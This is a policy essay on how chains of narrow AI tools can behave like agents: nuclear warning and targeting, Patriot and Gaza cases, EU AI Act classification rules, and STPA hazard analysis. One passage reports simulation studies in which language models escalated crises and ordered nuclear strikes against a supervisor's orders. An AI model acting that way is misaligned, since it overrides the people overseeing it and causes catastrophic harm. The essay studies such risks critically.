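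The group's goal can also differ from what anyone in it wants. Drexler observes that a company may raise the value of its shares by poisoning the society its shareholders live in, leaving them worse off. The company is effectively pursuing a higher share price, which is only a rough stand-in for the shareholders' interests.

An ordinary chain of narrow tools doesn't meet List and Pettit's conditions. The insurer's document reader, damage estimator and fraud model produce representations, such as the estimated cost of a repair, and the chain can act by paying or refusing. But no part of it specifies a result the chain should bring about. If the damage estimates drift 20% too high, the chain does nothing to correct them and keeps overpaying. The insurer does have a goal, and its managers may notice the losses.

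A small addition can change this. Suppose the insurer receives 600 claims a day, averaging $1,000 each, and refuses the 10% with the highest fraud scores, so it pays out $540,000. It then adds a program that adjusts the fraud threshold to keep daily payments at that level. After a hailstorm, claims rise to 800 a day. The program lowers the threshold until the chain again pays 540 claims and refuses the other 260, or 32.5%. At the old rate it would have refused 80. The chain now refuses 180 more claims a day to keep payments at $540,000, even though claimants are no more dishonest than before.

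This assembly represents its spending, has a target for it and acts to close the gap, so it arguably meets the three basic conditions about as well as the robot with the cylinders. It also compensates for corrections. If a manager tells the damage estimator to be more generous, payments rise and the program refuses more claims. The goal comes from a feedback loop that somebody added for a sensible reason, not from a powerful model or an effect of scale. Inspecting the three learned components would not reveal that loop.

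The chain is still a very limited agent. The essay *Decomposing agency capabilities without desires* divides agency into goals, awareness of the situation, the ability to plan and the ability to carry out plans, and argues that separate components could supply them. The insurer's chain has almost no ability to plan because it can only move one threshold. A general language model could fill that gap if the insurer asked it each week how to reduce payments and another program automatically applied the suggestions. A comment on the essay reasonably argues that parts which developed together should work better than an arbitrary mixture, as experience with bureaucracies suggests. An agent assembled from bought tools would therefore probably be clumsy, but it could still refuse many claims before the manager who set the budget read any of them.

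## Nuclear warning and military targeting as test cases

In nuclear warning and military targeting, a review can change the outcome only before someone fires. Nobody can call back a ballistic missile, whereas an insurer can still pay a claim that its software wrongly refused. The two military fields also seem to satisfy premise 4, that people review what matters, because a person with full authority makes the final decision. For American nuclear weapons, that person is the president.

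### From sensor to president

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network that lets leaders detect an attack, decide how to respond and send orders to their forces. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes the American network as a system of systems with, by some estimates, more than 200 parts. Several branches of the military run these parts, most of which also serve conventional missions.

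| Stage | What happens | Automation and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Satellites look for the heat of a launch, and radars track moving objects | Algorithms separate warheads from other objects |
| Warning | Software compares signals with preset thresholds and issues alerts | A contractor has been developing machine learning to remove false tracks |
| Data fusion | Command centers combine the tracks and compare them with intelligence | Software already combines data from hundreds of sensors |
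| Forecasting | Software calculates where and when each weapon will land | Specialists have discussed AI that predicts what an adversary will do |
| Option planning | Staff prepare possible responses | Software already presents options, and AI could generate and rank them |
| Decision | The president chooses | None, according to officials |
| Transmission | Orders go to bombers, submarines and missile crews | Software already composes messages, and AI could choose their route |

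Only one row of the table contains the launch decision, but every earlier row affects what the president knows when making it. The warning stage, for example, filters what reaches later stages. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software from Northrop Grumman, the contractor in the table, that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. If such a program wrongly discarded a real missile with an unusual flight path, officers at later stages might never learn there was an object to check.

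### What is public and what people infer

Some uses of AI are on the public record. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, has a tool called Pathfinder. It combines previously separate data from more than 300 sensors, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025). *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Federation of American Scientists, 2025) summarizes a workshop where 30 nuclear and AI specialists broadly agreed that early warning and signal processing already included AI.

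Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, seems to disagree. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3. Part of the disagreement is probably over what counts as AI. The workshop included "classic AI", programs that follow rules people wrote, which militaries have used in warning systems for decades. Shanahan is mostly concerned with newer learned models.

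Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that the integration of cutting-edge AI into NC3 has already begun. They acknowledge that much of NC3 is classified and that they had to draw inferences from open sources, some of which are weak support for their conclusion. They cite a partnership that lets researchers at nuclear weapons laboratories test OpenAI's models, but this isn't evidence about warning systems. They also cite a naval data link that they expect to include AI, although its maker doesn't mention any. Their conclusion is plausible, but an official announcement of a fielded system would be much better evidence.

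In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, which focused mainly on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. This is somewhat reassuring about the nuclear network itself, but less so about the systems next to it, because intelligence analysis also informs nuclear decisions.

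One such neighboring system may come from a request the Pentagon made to companies in September 2026 for AI that could make missile threats easier to identify, which Peck (2026) reported in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*. The request, the Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, is for software that combines satellite images, radar, video and classified reports within five seconds, and ideally two. The software should produce displays for people and feed automated command systems directly. It should also attach a confidence score and a record of where the data came from, which would avoid some of the problems with bare numbers that Sculley and colleagues describe. Although the request doesn't describe the tool as nuclear, a missile warning that begins in a conventional system could still reach the people who advise the president.

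### The promise that a human decides

US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which directs American nuclear forces, promised in 2025 to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use (full statement quoted in Mishra and Reiner). Officers often repeat the promise. At a symposium covered in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), one general told people not to worry about AI making decisions about nuclear use.

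The word "informing" makes this promise broader than it first appears. Software that combines data from 300 sensors informs the president's decision, and no person can check how it handles each reading. So either the promise excludes much of what the software does, or a person can be "in the loop" without reviewing what the software decides.

Major General Ty Neuman, who spoke at the same symposium, ran into this difficulty. He said people must stay in the loop because corrupted data could otherwise pass unnoticed. He also said AI must choose the route for the president's orders, because no human operator could tell which of a hundred paths an enemy had compromised. Each point is reasonable, but an operator who can't judge the paths can't review the software's choice among them. The operator could at most check that the message arrived intact.

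In October 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, said he expected AI to improve decisions, but he also called for research into "cascading effects of AI models, emergent and unexpected behaviors, and indirect integration", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. By indirect integration he meant AI that enters nuclear decision-making without anyone installing it there.

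Shanahan considers automated launch the gravest risk but also the easiest to understand and prohibit. He finds it harder to detect errors that pass through several systems before reaching a nuclear adviser. Suppose an image-recognition model mistakes covered trucks at a foreign base for mobile missile launchers. A language model then summarizes the week's images as "increased launcher activity", and an analyst copies the phrase into a briefing. Neither model belongs to NC3, and the president's advisers may not know that either one contributed.

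Shanahan wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He also wants the military to map how AI in conventional systems could influence nuclear decisions. That mapping would be a huge task because the Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many more systems connect to them. He says exercises are necessary but not enough, because no existing simulation can capture how the whole network would behave in a real crisis. He argues from experience and reasoning, without a documented case of AI distorting a nuclear assessment.

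Option planning raises a separate problem, because a president with only a few minutes to decide will probably choose from a short list. Cotton has said he would like to answer a president's request with options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. If software writes the list, it largely determines which responses the president never considers. This is the case Drexler describes, except that here the president can't safely assume that every option is good.

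Some evidence suggests that language models would be poor at drafting the options that military decision-makers choose from. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarizes a 2024 experiment in which five models acted as national decision-makers in simulated crises. All five showed some escalation, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study of 12 later models found similar behavior, including nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's orders. Both studies were simulations with models that are now old, and there is no public evidence that any state uses such models to plan nuclear strikes.

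Automated systems can also make most of a decision and leave only the last step to a person. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes Dead Hand, a system built by the Soviet Union. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it found them, it checked for a communications link to the leadership. If there was no link, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker. The officer still made the final decision, but the system had already determined who would make it and supplied the reason to fire. An officer cut off from the leadership would have had few ways to check whether the leaders were really dead.

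A state might want to go further and remove human control because the danger of doing so could make its nuclear threats more effective. In survey experiments, Schwartz and Horowitz presented British members of Parliament and the public with threats from Russia in an invented crisis. They found some evidence, though not consistent across the studies, that people considered a nuclear threat more credible or were more willing to give in to it when a machine would carry it out.

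### When two alarms share a mistake

Saltini and colleagues report that the American system issues an alert only after at least two independent sensor systems detect a possible threat. This is a good rule, but it depends heavily on whether the systems are actually independent. The numbers below are illustrative, since the real rates aren't public.

Suppose the chance of an attack on any given occasion is 1 in 100,000, so a billion occasions would include 10,000 attacks. Two warning channels, one using satellites and the other radar, each detect 99% of attacks and give a false alarm on 0.1% of occasions without an attack.

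| Alarms | During an attack | With no attack | Chance that an attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel, ignoring the other | 9,900 | 999,990 | About 1% |
| Both channels, independent | 9,801 | About 1,000 | About 91% |
| Both channels, with shared software | 9,801 | About 500,000 | About 2% |

The last row assumes that both channels use the same software to decide whether a signal is a missile. If one channel gives a false alarm, the other then has a 50% chance of giving one too. Let *q* be that chance. The probability of an attack after two alarms is

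(0.00001 × 0.99²) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.99² + 0.99999 × 0.001 × *q*)

When the channels are independent, *q* equals the ordinary false-alarm rate of 0.001, and the chance of a real attack is 91%. With *q* at 0.5, the chance is 2%, hardly better than with one alarm. Even much weaker dependence, with *q* at 0.01 so that one false alarm in a hundred is accompanied by a second, lowers the chance to about one half.

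The officer at the end sees the same two alarms in every case. To tell 91% from 2%, she would need to know how the software produced the alarms or have a source of information that doesn't pass through it. More training or authority wouldn't help her tell the difference.

On November 9, 1979, data from a training scenario entered NORAD's live warning system, and screens at several American command centers showed a massive Soviet attack. The screens agreed because they displayed the same wrong data. Officers contacted the sensor sites, which had detected nothing, and concluded within minutes that the attack wasn't real. That check would have been much less useful if the sites had relied on the same software for all their data.

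The result also depends on the starting estimate of the chance of attack. In a serious crisis, that chance might be 1 in 1,000. Two independent alarms would then imply a 99.9% probability of attack, while two alarms from shared software would imply 66%, so about one such pair in three would still be false. Agahi makes the related point that AI may be good at detecting launches but may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a genuine threat.

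### The case for AI in warning

None of this shows that AI would make warning worse. Technical failures caused several past nuclear false alarms, and Agahi describes three ways AI could prevent more of them. It could remove false missile tracks, compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of real ones, and detect when a sensor's readings look like those of a broken one. The last seems especially valuable because it would give officers a reason to doubt an alarm.

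Suppose better software cuts each channel's false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01%. If the channels stay independent, two alarms now imply an attack with 99.9% probability instead of 91%. But if the software also makes a false alarm in the second channel 50% likely whenever the first has one, the probability is only 16%. The false-alarm rate would then have to fall 500-fold from the original 0.1% to make double false alarms as rare as they were with independent channels. Designers could therefore lose the benefit of better software by running the same program in both channels, even if the program is excellent. They could avoid this by giving the channels software from different developers, trained on different data, and by testing how often both fail together.

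AI could also give leaders more time. Suppose a leader has 20 minutes from the first detection, and officers take six of them to confirm the attack. If software reduces that to two, the leader has 18 minutes to decide instead of 14. Some participants at the Federation of American Scientists workshop favored AI for this reason. Others worried that faster analysis would encourage faster decisions, erasing the gain. They also pointed out that states can create time in other ways, such as changing doctrine, and that the United States had no agreed method for comparing these with AI.

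The workshop's general conclusion seems sensible. Its members worried least about uses such as predictive maintenance, where there is real data to learn from and people have time to check the output. They worried most about high-stakes uses with little real data and little time for oversight. Detecting a nuclear attack is an extreme example, since nobody has data on what a large one looks like to modern sensors.

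### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot, an American air-defense system, shows what can happen when people have about a minute to check a machine's classification. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The software labeled objects in the sky using rules rather than modern machine learning, but a learned component could easily perform the same narrow function today.

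The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22. The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, based on its flight path. The battery sent an electronic query to check whether the object was friendly and got no answer, probably because the aircraft's equipment had failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They believed they were under attack and fired, killing both men aboard the Tornado.

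The board traced the accident to several causes. The criteria for labelling something an anti-radiation missile were too broad. The battery lacked its own communications links to headquarters, so the crew had poor information about what else was in the air. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognizing false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would probably have changed enough for the system to relabel it.

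Like the units in Maier's air-defense example, this battery could still detect, classify and fire without its links. But it lost the independent information that might have shown the crew that the label was wrong. A unit that can fire without the wider network therefore needs another way to check its targets.

On April 2, a Patriot battery killed a US Navy pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after the system mistook his F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes a misunderstanding at an interface. The battery was in automatic firing mode, and only the launchers' standby status kept it from firing. A headquarters officer ordered the launchers to be ready, apparently as preparation, but because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired.

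In a report summary released in 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot a substantial success against ballistic missiles. But it also found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators learned to trust the software, an approach designed for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of one in 20,500, which would look excellent in a test. As in the warning calculation, even a low error rate can do great harm when nearly everything the system detects is harmless.

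### Target recommendations in Gaza

In air defense, people have little time because the threat arrives quickly. In target selection, they can run short of time because there are so many recommendations. The most detailed public account of this concerns Israel's war in Gaza after October 7, 2023.

Israel's military has acknowledged using the Gospel, a system that helps produce targets quickly. Mishra and Reiner describe it as processing battlefield data to make tactical recommendations. The military says it aims for the system's recommendations to match what a human analyst would identify. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that a targeting system had increased the number of targets produced in Gaza from about 50 a year to 100 a day.

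The more serious allegations concern another system, Lavender. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, Lavender scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at its peak had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. A second program, called "Where's Daddy?", signaled when a marked person had entered the family home. Officers then approved strikes. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target at that stage, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

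The military denied the central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that its information systems are "merely tools for analysts". It described the system in question as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently examine each target to verify that it complies with international law and military directives.

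If the officers' account is accurate, a 20-second check could not have amounted to a review of the decision. Checking a person's sex could reveal that the system had marked a woman by mistake, but not that it had marked the wrong man. The officers said an earlier check of several hundred cases had found the system right about 90% of the time. Checking only sex would pass every man among the other 10%.

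At 20 seconds per name, one officer could go through 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At ten minutes per name, the same list would take about 6,170 hours, or three years of full-time work. The difference suggests how strongly the size of a list can push reviewers toward a short check. These totals don't describe actual strikes, because the military didn't attack everyone on the list and the list changed with the threshold.

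Outsiders can't check the main facts in dispute. The Gospel's existence is officially acknowledged, but the claims about 20-second reviews and the 90% figure come from anonymous officers. The military's rules require independent examination, but officers under pressure may not have followed them. Logs of how long analysts spent on each case and which sources they opened would resolve much of the disagreement, but any such logs are classified. Both sides may also be partly right, if analysts examined some targets carefully and approved lower-ranking ones in seconds.

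### Targeting by other forces

Other militaries have adopted similar tools. Mishra and Reiner report that Ukraine uses AI in drone operations. According to Agahi, the US military used AI in the 2026 war against Iran to analyze intelligence and identify potential targets, which greatly reduced the time needed for targeting. Scharre and Depp describe the American use more cautiously, as support for intelligence analysis and planning. Both descriptions could fit the same software, because analysis that highlights a building can come very close to recommending it as a target.

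Agahi also discusses the strike on an elementary school in Minab on February 28, 2026, which killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The use of AI elsewhere in a campaign doesn't establish that AI proposed a particular target. To determine whether it did, investigators would need to trace the target back through the chain to the person or system that first listed it.

Target generation seems likely to get faster. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool that uses AI agents for this purpose and reports continuing concerns about how to govern such agents. Speed could help a commander find an alternative when civilians enter a target area. It also makes review the bottleneck. If a tool produces options ten times faster and the unit uses all of them, analysts have a tenth of the time to review each one.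 Commanders can prevent this by asking for fewer options, but they have to choose to give up some of the speed.

### Law and state commitments in late 2026

States have promised more about the launch decision than about the steps before it. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had made a broader commitment in a 2022 United Nations paper, which, like STRATCOM's statement, covers actions critical to "informing" nuclear decisions as well as executing them. Shanahan notes that the paper doesn't mention AI. He also found that an early draft of a US declaration on military AI included this language, but the final version left out nuclear weapons.

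By 2025, four of the five major nuclear powers had made political statements supporting human control, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but they had no shared understanding of what it requires in practice. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that international agreements now need to turn the principle into operational safeguards.

American law on AI in nuclear decisions may soon become more specific. In the defense act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated that AI should not compromise the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. This is a statement of policy, not a detailed prohibition. A draft for fiscal year 2027, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026, would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Arms Control Association's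 *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that, unlike a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, the draft would not ban AI in nuclear targeting. The quoted wording also appears not to cover warning, data fusion or option planning.

For conventional weapons, the committee's draft would require more than human approval. Operators would need adequate monitoring data and a way to intervene, and systems would have to record the data and logic behind target selection. The military would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. These records could help investigators determine whether a review was genuine. However, the office that would oversee testing faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, and the same draft urges the military to "maximize uses" of the technology. According to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the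 House and Senate*, as of mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defense bill, while the Senate version had passed only in committee.

International rules are further away. According to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly resolution on these weapons. But participants in separate UN talks that ended in November 2026 agreed only to keep talking and made no firm commitment to restrict the weapons, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

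## Judging the assembled system as a whole

If a system can behave in ways that none of its narrow components does alone, the obvious remedy is to assess the system as well as the components. The EU's AI Act exempts some narrow components from its strictest rules, but the European Commission has proposed withdrawing the exemption when such components jointly influence a decision about a person.

### The four exemptions in Article 6(3)

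The Act lists particular uses of AI in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. A system intended for one of these uses is normally *high-risk*. High-risk systems are allowed, but the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight.

Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt such a system if it meets any of four conditions. The examples below come from the Act's preamble and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

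| Condition | Qualifies | Doesn't qualify |
|---|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents in a visa file as "useful" or "less useful" |
| It improves the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Checking a person's decision and offering a substantially different one |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Finding inconsistencies in a teacher's grading | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
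| It prepares for an assessment | Finding the laws relevant to a claim for benefits | Recommending an outcome for a particular claim |

The provider judges for itself whether its system qualifies. If it decides that the system does, it must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, but neither the provider nor its customers have the duties that come with a high-risk system. Authorities can check the classification later and penalize a provider that used it to get around the rules.

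These exemptions rest on roughly the same reasoning as premises 1 and 2. A system that meets one of the conditions typically doesn't "materially influence" the outcome of a decision, so the Act presumes that it poses no significant risk. The provider doesn't have to show separately that its system is harmless.

Despite the four exemptions, a system for a listed use is always high-risk if it *profiles* people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work. The Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions. It could be exempt under the third condition, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

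When classifying a system, the Commission gives little weight to premise 4, that people review what matters. A provider can't exempt a system just by requiring human involvement, which counts only as evidence that the system's task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work. The third condition also requires "proper" human review before the system's findings change an earlier assessment. The Commission interprets this as a meaningful and comprehensive review in which the reviewer goes back to the material behind that assessment, which would exclude most one-click approvals.

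### What the draft guidelines add

Under paragraph 75 of the draft, several AI systems that form part of a more complex one count as a single system for classification if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The Commission says it wants to stop companies from avoiding the rules through system design, so "split architectures are assessed as a whole". The same principle applies to AI agents that coordinate through linked actions, provided that together they serve a high-risk purpose.

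Under paragraph 90, a tool that performs a narrow procedural task, and would be exempt on its own, loses its exemption when it belongs to such a combination. This amounts to an official rejection of premise 3, at least for the uses the Act lists. It also helps with a problem the SCHUFA judgment left open, where several scores decide a case together and none has a determining role.

Paragraph 76 limits the principle by allowing procedural or preparatory functions linked to a high-risk system to stay exempt if they are "genuinely separable" from it and don't produce outputs that materially influence the examination of an individual case.

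The line between these paragraphs could be hard to draw. The Commission says that a program that scans visa documents and files them in fixed folders could be exempt, even though it supplies material to the officer who examines the case. The important condition is that the program doesn't evaluate, filter out or hide any documents. The officer can still read everything the applicant submitted, so a misfiled letter wouldn't necessarily cause a visa to be refused. If another program scored the applicant from those folders, the same mistake could decide the outcome. A sensible reading of the draft would therefore depend more on whether a person still sees what went into a tool than on how simple the tool's task is.

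The European Commission's interpretation isn't binding, and the final guidelines won't be either, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the draft guidelines on May 19, 2026, and took comments until July 23. According to Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance services, the Commission promised to adopt a final version by the end of the year, but it doesn't appear to have done so by early December.

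The rules are also late. They were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026, but an amendment postponed this to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products such as machinery, the new date is August 2, 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an overview that its research service updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. A provider that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the corresponding requirements. By October, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers providers' quality management.

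### A recruitment chain under the draft

The hiring chain described earlier rejected 9,700 of 10,000 applicants before any person saw them. Its eligibility filter, which removed 4,000, could easily consist of two tools from different suppliers. One reads each CV and fills in fixed fields such as "nursing license", and the other sorts the applications into folders by those fields. The employer's settings then pass only the "licensed" folder to the ranking model, so applicants are rejected because of how the tools are connected, even though neither tool rejects anyone itself.

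The draft's general tests would probably give these results, though the answers depend on details of each product.

| Tool | Judged alone | Judged with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| CV reader | Exempt, because it turns free text into structured data | Part of a high-risk system |
| Sorter | Exempt, if it uses fixed categories and doesn't judge suitability | Part of a high-risk system |
| Ranking model | High-risk, because it scores people and predicts how they will perform | Part of a high-risk system |
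| Summarizer | Unclear. It changes how information looks, but it also chooses what to leave out | Part of a high-risk system |
| Interview scheduler | Exempt, if it only finds a free time for people the manager has chosen | Still exempt, because it is separable |
| Checker that compares the manager's finished choices with past ones | Exempt, unless it evaluates the manager or the applicants | Still exempt, if a person properly reviews what it flags |

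The ranking model makes the employer's system high-risk regardless of the other tools. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as a high-risk use. Paragraph 75 matters more for a smaller employer that buys only the reader and the sorter and has its staff read every application in the "licensed" folder. Both tools may be exempt if judged separately, but judging them together shows that they reject 4,000 people whose applications nobody has read.

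Testing the whole chain can also reveal problems that testing the reader alone would miss. Suppose the reader overlooks 1 license in 100, an error rate most buyers would accept. About 60 qualified nurses would then be among the 4,000 rejected. If all the mistakes involve foreign licenses, and 5% of qualified applicants have one, the chain rejects about one in five of that group. Someone would see this by sending the CVs of known nurses through the entire chain and counting who gets through. The reader's supplier, which counts correctly filled fields, might see only a score of 99%.

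### How STPA works

The draft guidelines cover when to treat a combination as one system, but not how to analyze it. One established method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed from her work on accidents in which no part failed. Engineers use it in aviation, rail, defense and the car industry. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes its four steps. The clinic from the first section can serve as an example. There, one program transcribes phone calls, another summarizes them and a third ranks them by urgency.

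1. **Identify the losses.** Analysts begin with outcomes that the people concerned can't accept, such as a patient dying because help came too late. They then identify *hazards*, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss under bad conditions. One hazard here is that a patient with an emergency waits in the routine queue. Turning the hazard around gives a constraint, that no emergency may wait there.
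2. **Draw the control structure.** This is a diagram of who or what gives instructions to whom, and what information comes back. The ranking program controls the order of the queue, a nurse controls who gets a call back, and a manager controls how many nurses are on duty. The transcript and the summary are information for the ranking program.
3. **Find unsafe control actions.** For every instruction in the diagram, analysts consider four ways in which it could create a hazard.
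4. **Work out loss scenarios.** For each unsafe action, they look for what could cause it, including causes in which everything works as designed.

The third step gives the following results for one instruction, in which the ranking program marks a call as urgent.

| Way the instruction can be unsafe | In the clinic |
|---|---|
| The program doesn't give it | An emergency stays in the routine queue |
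| The program gives it wrongly | So many minor calls are urgent that an emergency waits behind them |
| The timing or order is wrong | The mark appears after the last nurse has gone home |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The mark expires after 30 minutes, though nobody has called back |

The fourth step concerns the connections between components. Suppose a caller asks for an appointment, and the line drops before she mentions her chest pain. The transcriber records every word correctly, the summarizer accurately writes "wants an appointment", and the ranking program reasonably puts her in the routine queue. She calls again and mentions the pain. But the clinic's phone system combines repeat calls from the same number to avoid duplicates, and the ranking program ranks each entry only once, so she stays in the routine queue.

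No program has made a mistake, and a better transcriber wouldn't help her. The clinic could fix this by ranking an entry again whenever something new arrives, which takes almost no effort once somebody has noticed the problem.

STPA treats people, like programs, as controllers who act on the information they have. If the urgent queue is empty because the ranking program has crashed, the nurse may think it's a quiet afternoon. Showing her the time of the last ranking would help. The manager may look only at average waiting times and never learn that some patients gave up and went to the emergency room. An evaluation of the three models wouldn't include either problem, because neither is a fault in a model.

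### The evidence for STPA

The traditional alternative, *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), goes through the parts one by one. Engineers list the ways each part could fail and trace the effects. In the clinic, this would quickly turn up the possibility that the transcriber mishears "chest", but it would be less likely to turn up the combined calls, because no part fails in that scenario. The owner of a single component can do FMEA without a diagram of the whole system. Engineers can also combine it with failure rates to estimate how often something will go wrong, whereas STPA does not produce probabilities.

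Mylius reports that companies developing the most advanced AI find hazards through workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, and that their safety frameworks describe no systematic method. He applied STPA to a published plan for safely running a language-model agent inside an AI company, and concluded that the method can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. He recommends using it alongside model evaluations and capability thresholds.

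He also cites a pilot study at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months used STPA to analyze a service's reliability. They found defects, and finding them sooner "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". If that is right, the analysis was cheap compared with what a major outage can cost a company of that size.

This evidence is encouraging but thin. The Google figure is a judgment made in hindsight, and an important defect is easier to recognize after it has caused an outage. Mylius's study is a demonstration by someone looking for what STPA could add. A stronger test, which neither study ran, would give two teams the same system and equal time, with one using STPA and the other FMEA, and count the later accidents each had anticipated. The case for STPA therefore depends mostly on its logic, which seems sound for accidents like the chemical reactor's,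 where an analyst looking only for broken parts would have found none.

The method also depends on the diagram being complete, because analysts won't ask about a connection that nobody has drawn, such as the marketing team's quiet use of a fraud score.

### When nobody owns the whole

Someone needs access to every part of the system to draw the diagram, and authority over those parts to act on it. A law or code can require a company to have such a person. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how providers of general-purpose models should assign responsibility for risk under a code that accompanies the AI Act. They have to make people responsible for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. They also have to give those people enough staff, money,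 information and computing power.

All of this happens inside a single provider. An assembly of separately owned tools has no management that could hand out the four roles.

Sometimes no owner can see the problem, even when each does its job. A nurse with a foreign license might apply to 20 hospitals. If each hospital used a different CV reader, and each reader independently missed 1% of licenses, the chance that all 20 would miss hers would be 0.01²⁰, or practically zero. If all 20 use the same reader and she sends them the same CV, the chance is about 1 in 100, and she then can't get an interview at any of them. Each hospital could test its whole chain and find an error rate of 1%, but nobody is responsible for the 20 chains together. The supplier comes closest, but it may never learn whom the hospitals reject.

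One reply is to put the duty on whoever connects the tools, which the AI Act partly does. Under Article 25(1), a customer can take on a provider's obligations by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that uses a general CV reader and a general sorter to reject applicants may well have changed their purpose in this way. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which should make this clearer.

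The duty seems to belong with the party that made the connection, because that party knows the connection exists, chose it for a reason and can usually undo it. For the same reasons, it is the natural party to run a severability test. But it may be a care home with 12 employees and no engineers. It can't judge the combination unless its suppliers disclose what their tools assume and guarantee, as in assume-guarantee reasoning, and a small customer has little power to demand this. A duty to connect carefully therefore requires a matching duty on suppliers to disclose this information.

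It also wouldn't help the nurse much. Each hospital made its own connection and can take responsibility for it, but the harm comes from 20 hospitals making the same one. Someone who can see the whole market, such as a regulator, would have to look for that harm.

### More combinations than tests

Even an owner with full access can't test every combination of tool versions. If a chain has five tools and each has had 12 versions in the past year, there are 12⁵, or 248,832, combinations. Most of them will never run, so this number overstates the problem. If each tool is updated once a month, on different days, the owner runs 60 new combinations a year.

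That is still a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that a chain's error rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 randomly chosen cases with no errors, so sixty such tests take about 18,000 cases. If a person needs ten minutes to work out the right answer for each, that comes to 3,000 hours a year, or nearly two full-time jobs. A national health service could afford the staff, but a care home couldn't. Reusing old cases would save much of the work, but developers could then gradually tune the chain to cases they have already seen.

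The owner can reduce the number of combinations by accepting updates only once a quarter, all at once. It then needs four tests a year, which take about 200 hours in total. Urgent security fixes can't wait for the next quarter, and some suppliers update their tools remotely whether or not customers agree. But for many chains, quarterly updating is probably the cheapest safety measure available, because it requires only a contract that lets the customer decide when to update.

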